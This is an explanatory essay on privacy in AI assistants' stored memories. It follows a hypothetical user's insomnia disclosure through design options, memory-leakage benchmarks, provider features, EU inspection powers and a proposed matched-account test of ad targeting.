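Suppose a background process reads the note about Ana's insomnia to improve the answers she gets, which the note's label allows. It then adds "interested in sleep products" to a list of her interests. The new entry doesn't mention health, and unless the software copies the note's restrictions to it, nothing bars its use for advertising. The ad software could then use the entry to choose a mattress ad without reading the note.

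Byun and colleagues explicitly left this kind of information flow out of their paper. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a short-lived certificate that ties an agent's action to the user's current request, but notes that the certificate doesn't prove later uses of the data comply.

One solution is for each new entry to inherit the restrictions on everything used to write it. "Interested in sleep products" then couldn't be used for advertising, because it was written from the note about insomnia, which can't be either. But a summary of Ana's whole month would inherit the restrictions on every fact in it. This does little harm if the only restriction is a ban on advertising, because the assistant can still use the summary to help her. The summary soon becomes useless, though, if each fact can be used only for a particular task.

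Inheritance is also crude when a second AI model compresses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers, as Sampson and Bogen describe. Software could mark the whole string as partly based on health information, but couldn't easily remove the information about insomnia and keep the rest.

### Leaving it to the model

The second design does not require anyone to define purposes in advance. The model receives the memories of Ana's insomnia, debts and separation with every request, and a good model might suggest the quiet room and leave her separation out of a job application. But the instruction applies only to the model that writes the answers. Ad software is a separate program that can read the same stored memories, so the instruction does not stop a company from using them to choose ads.

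An update can also make a model worse at judging which memories are appropriate to share. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can have this effect even if the examples are harmless. A company would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) combines the two designs. A model classifies each memory, for example by subject and certainty, and assesses the user's request. Fixed rules then determine which memories reach the answering model. An auditor could read those rules, but they work only if the classification is right. If the first model filed Ana's remark about sleep under housing because it appeared in a conversation about rent, a rule protecting health information would miss it.

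### Leaks in current systems

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the second design. The researchers, who worked at Meta, invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave eight models all the facts about a person and asked for messages to recipients such as landlords, employers and doctors. GPT-5, answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy, had labelled which facts each message needed and which would be inappropriate. The researchers counted only the labels on which all three agreed.

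They ran each task five times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong. GPT-4o leaked the fewest facts, 15 percent, but its messages contained only 44 percent of the facts they needed. GPT-5 leaked 25 percent and included 57 percent. Qwen-3 32B, an open model, leaked 69 percent and included 58 percent.

Leaks accumulate with use. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40, and reached 25 percent only when the researchers ran every task five times. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact in any one message, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* messages is

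1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each message carries a 1 percent risk of a leak, the risk of at least one leak over 100 messages is 63 percent. An assistant could therefore go weeks without a leak and then mention Ana's insomnia to her landlord.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often memories intrude on unrelated conversations. Each of 18 models answered 200 cases three times, and failed a case if an irrelevant memory clearly affected any of the three answers. The median failure rate was 53 percent, with a range from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a version of Qwen3. These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to make models fail.

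The test also included 100 questions that required memory, so that a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring all its memories. GPT-5.2 failed on 23 percent of these. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 2 percent of them, and it failed on 18 percent of the cases with irrelevant memories. A model can be fairly good at both using relevant memories and ignoring irrelevant ones, though most of the models tested were not.

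Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a simple change on the same cases. They grouped memories under headings such as health, housing and finance, but still gave the model all of them. When the software could also add its own headings, leakage fell in all seven models they tested, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The method worked less well when a memory was under the wrong heading or belonged under several, as Ana's remark about sleep might.

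The table compares this with filters that remove memories before the model sees them.

| Study and method | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Failed to make full use of a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues: all memories | 50% | 19–20% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: another model selects memories | 31% | 27% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: only memories very similar to the question | 0% | 97% |
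| Hannoon and colleagues: all memories in one list | 56% | 23% |
| Hannoon and colleagues: all memories under flexible headings | about 47% | 21% |
| Hannoon and colleagues: only memories fairly similar to the question | 24% | 71% |

The similarity filters stop many leaks, but they also remove most of the memories that would have helped. Similarity is a poor substitute for purpose, since a note about insomnia is useful for answering a question about hotels even though the two aren't very similar. None of these methods uses purpose labels, so the table doesn't show how well labels would work.

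### Sensitive history and requests to forget

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants bring up sensitive history unprompted. It pairs each of 2,400 everyday requests, such as one for a quiet Saturday plan, with a history containing a sensitive disclosure. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of earlier information. Without access to the history, the four models tested averaged 0.3 or less. With access, GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and the other three averaged between 51 and 83.

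The memory systems that retrieved only a few entries passed the sensitive disclosure to the models in 23 to 30 percent of cases. The models scored about as high without it, probably because they still received related entries or summaries. Blocking the note about Ana's insomnia might therefore achieve little if a summary still described her as exhausted.

Adding one sentence that told the models to hold back reduced their average scores to 0.3 or less, but Mireshghallah and colleagues found that privacy instructions made models share either everything or nothing. The results probably differ because the tasks do. In the main HUSH-Bench test, a model can get a perfect score by never mentioning sensitive history, but a letter to a landlord may require one private fact and not another. In a smaller HUSH-Bench test, users reopened a sensitive topic themselves, and the models went beyond what the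 request justified in 48 to 85 percent of cases.

A shortened conversation history could also keep a user's preference but lose the request to forget it. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, cut long invented histories to about 5 percent of their length and had two models choose the best reply from four options. On most questions, the short versions worked as well as the full history. But on 30 questions in which the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points with retrieved sentences and by 33.3 points with a summary.

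Thirty questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that when a user asks a company to forget something, the company should delete the stored information rather than instruct the model not to use it, because that instruction can get lost.

All these studies examine what appears in answers, so they can't show whether an advertising system has read a memory. An assistant could get a perfect score on all their tests while the company used Ana's insomnia to choose her ads. Xu and colleagues say that silent profiling needs separate tests.

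### What providers have built

The separate project memories in Claude and ChatGPT are a simple version of the first design, since software keeps the information apart and the model doesn't have to judge. OpenAI went further in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions with its own conversations, files and memories. OpenAI said ordinary chats could not access them.

The separation would help if Ana asked about her insomnia there. But as with projects, it depends on where she types, so a passing remark in another chat would stay with her ordinary conversations.

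Miranda Bogen and Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy & Technology called both features a helpful start but too blunt in *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier* (*MIT Technology Review*, January 2026). They argue that memory needs more structure before controls can work. A system should distinguish single facts, groups of related facts, and broad categories such as health, and it should record where and when it learned each fact. They also think companies may need to keep memories in structured databases for now, because these are easier to divide and inspect than information built into the model.

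The inferred interest in sleep products supports their argument. If the system doesn't record that this entry came from Ana's remark about insomnia, neither she nor the company can reliably find and delete it. But structure can also help advertisers. A company that has sorted its users' memories into health, money and relationships can more easily keep them from its ad software or select the ones most useful for targeting ads, so someone outside the company needs to check which it does.

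### Records and inspections

Ana could start by requesting her data under the GDPR. The copy should include inferences about her, and the company must tell her what it uses the data for. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a bank customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees had looked. Ana could argue that she is entitled to the same information when ad software reads her memories. But the company prepares the answer itself, and she has little way of knowing whether it is complete.

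Access logs would provide better evidence. Each time a program read a memory, the system would record the program, the memory, the time and the purpose. An auditor could then search for reads by the ad software. But a log covers only the access routes the company has connected to it. A "personalisation" program might also read the note about insomnia for a permitted purpose and pass a conclusion to the ad software, so an auditor would have to follow the program's output too.

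Data protection authorities in the EU can demand information from a company and gain access to its premises and equipment. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order very large services, which now include ChatGPT, to give it access to their databases and algorithms. These services must also pay for an independent audit every year.

Leathern warns in *AI Agents and Privacy* that such inspections can themselves invade privacy. To verify how an agent behaves, an auditor may need to see its memory and its picture of the user's inner life. Inspectors can avoid much of this by creating fictional users and following only their data through the company's systems. For example, they could mention an unusual made-up illness in a fictional user's conversation, then search the advertising records for it or for labels based on it.

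### A test with matched accounts

Outsiders can also test a service without the company's help by creating accounts that differ in only one respect. Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta did this with Google's ads in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). They sent only some of their automated browsers to websites about substance abuse. Those browsers later received different ads from the rest, including some for a rehabilitation centre, although Google's settings page showed no corresponding interest. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had inferred something or the centre was advertising to people who had visited its site.

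A similar test for ChatGPT could use new American accounts on the free plan, with memory and personalised ads turned on. Testers would use every account to ask for help with the same letter. In a random half of the accounts, they would apologise for being muddled because of insomnia, and in the other half because of a busy month. A week later, they would use all the accounts to ask the same questions about bedroom furniture and a weekend away, and count the ads for mattresses and other sleep products in each group.

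Suppose 5 percent of the accounts that mentioned a busy month saw such an ad, compared with 10 percent of those that mentioned insomnia. The testers would need about 430 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 6 percent of the insomnia accounts saw the ad, they would need more than 8,000 in each group.

Two additions would make the results more informative. The testers could repeat the experiment with ad personalisation turned off. If the difference disappeared, stored information would be the likely cause. They could also have some accounts delete the conversation and any memory of the insomnia, wait a month, and then ask about furniture. If those accounts still saw more ads for sleep products, the company had probably kept an inference drawn from the deleted information. This test would work even if the company had labelled the inference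 in a way that a search of its records might miss.

A difference would show that the disclosure had affected the ads, but not which program had used it or whether the use was unlawful. Finding no difference would prove even less, because it could mean that no mattress company was bidding that week or that OpenAI had recognised the accounts as fake. New accounts also have no purchase history and don't appear on advertisers' customer lists, so the test would miss any use that combined such data with memory.

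The test would also fail to detect a company that trained its advertising model on the conversations, because that model would choose ads for both groups. Counting ads would also miss a product recommended in the assistant's answer because of the user's insomnia. To detect that, the testers would also have to compare answers, and ask each question many times because the wording changes each time.
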